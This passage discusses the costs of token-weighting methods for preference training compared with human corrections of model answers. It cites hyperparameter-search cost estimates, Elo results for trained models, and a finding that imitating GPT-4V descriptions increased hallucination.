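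A search over 18 settings, like the one Yoon and colleagues ran for ConfPO, would take about 690 GPU-hours with 200,000 pairs. At $3 an hour, it would cost about $2,070, nearly all of the $2,130 difference in cost between the corrections and GAW-PO's weights. Searching on a subset would cost less, and plain DPO needs some tuning too. But a search on the small human dataset would take less compute, because a full RLHF-V training run took less than an hour on eight A100s, an older type of GPU, so 18 runs would take under 144 GPU-hours.

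AttentionPO requires a prompt that makes the model act as a judge. Huang and colleagues used a general prompt, but a specialised task may need its own criteria for a better answer. They also had to choose a layer and decide how many opening tokens to treat as an attention sink, and another model may need different settings. If a researcher's time costs $100 an hour, about 21 hours of this work would use up the $2,130.

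Human annotation also takes preparation. Before their main collection, CH-Wang and colleagues ran a pilot in which three people marked 100 responses. They then sorted the explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. This work takes about the same effort for 100 answers as for 10,000, so it adds the most effort per answer when the dataset is small.

Automatic weights also inherit errors in the preference labels, so a method can correctly identify the decisive word and still change its probability in the wrong direction. Corrections can be wrong too, but judging a few replaced words is often easier than ranking two whole answers.

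### What the corrected words are worth

Token weights can change how strongly a model learns from each word in a pair of answers, but they can't add words that neither answer contains. If both answers give Sydney as the capital of Australia, no set of weights will add "Canberra". A person can add it by correcting one of the answers, and training can then make the right answer more likely.

CH-Wang and colleagues tested a compromise in which people marked the passages they disliked in answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the model rewrote those passages one at a time. Its prompt included the annotator's comments and the source document. The researchers then trained the same model on different pairs made from the original and rewritten answers. The table gives Elo ratings, which summarise wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons. A 100-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%.

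| Training data | Elo, human judges | Elo, automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1383 | 1355 |
| Rewritten answers, fine-tuning only | 1377 | 1353 |
| Human choices between two answers | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original against first repair | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original against full rewrite | 1612 | 1617 |
| Each repair against the version before it | 1634 | 1629 |

Full rewrites beat ordinary choices by 147 points with human judges, which implies a win rate of about 70%. Both used 277 pairs, so the number of pairs doesn't explain the gap. The human ratings rest on only 263 comparisons among seven models, and the 95% interval for the gap between choices and the best method runs from 4 to 247 points. Using every repair as a separate pair added little to the full rewrites.

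The 9% increase in annotation time is better compared with the rise in rating from 1465, for choices alone, to 1612 or 1634, because the methods rated 1612 and 1634 both need the marks. CH-Wang and colleagues instead describe the rise from 1612 to 1634 as the gain from that extra time.

Training the model only to imitate the rewritten answers didn't improve it at all. The repairs helped only when training contrasted them with the original text. The group didn't try using the same marks as token weights on the original answers, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the new words and how much from knowing where the faults were. Pairing the repairs with the originals also brought back the problem of nearly identical responses. Plain DPO sometimes failed catastrophically on the step-by-step repairs, and the group had to choose among four training losses.

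Model repairs are a good substitute for human rewriting when the model can find the right answer, as it could here by consulting the source document. They are less promising when the original mistake came from missing knowledge, because a note that "Sydney" is wrong helps only if the model can work out the right city.

A stronger model could write the text instead, but training on its text can increase hallucination. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,200 image descriptions by GPT-4V, a much more capable model. Their model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of its responses with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, about where it had been before any training. They concluded that the model had learned to describe more detail than it could see. A correction that changes only the faulty words doesn't train the model to add such detail. But this test used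 imitation instead of preference pairs, so it doesn't show what would have happened if GPT-4V had corrected the model's own answers.
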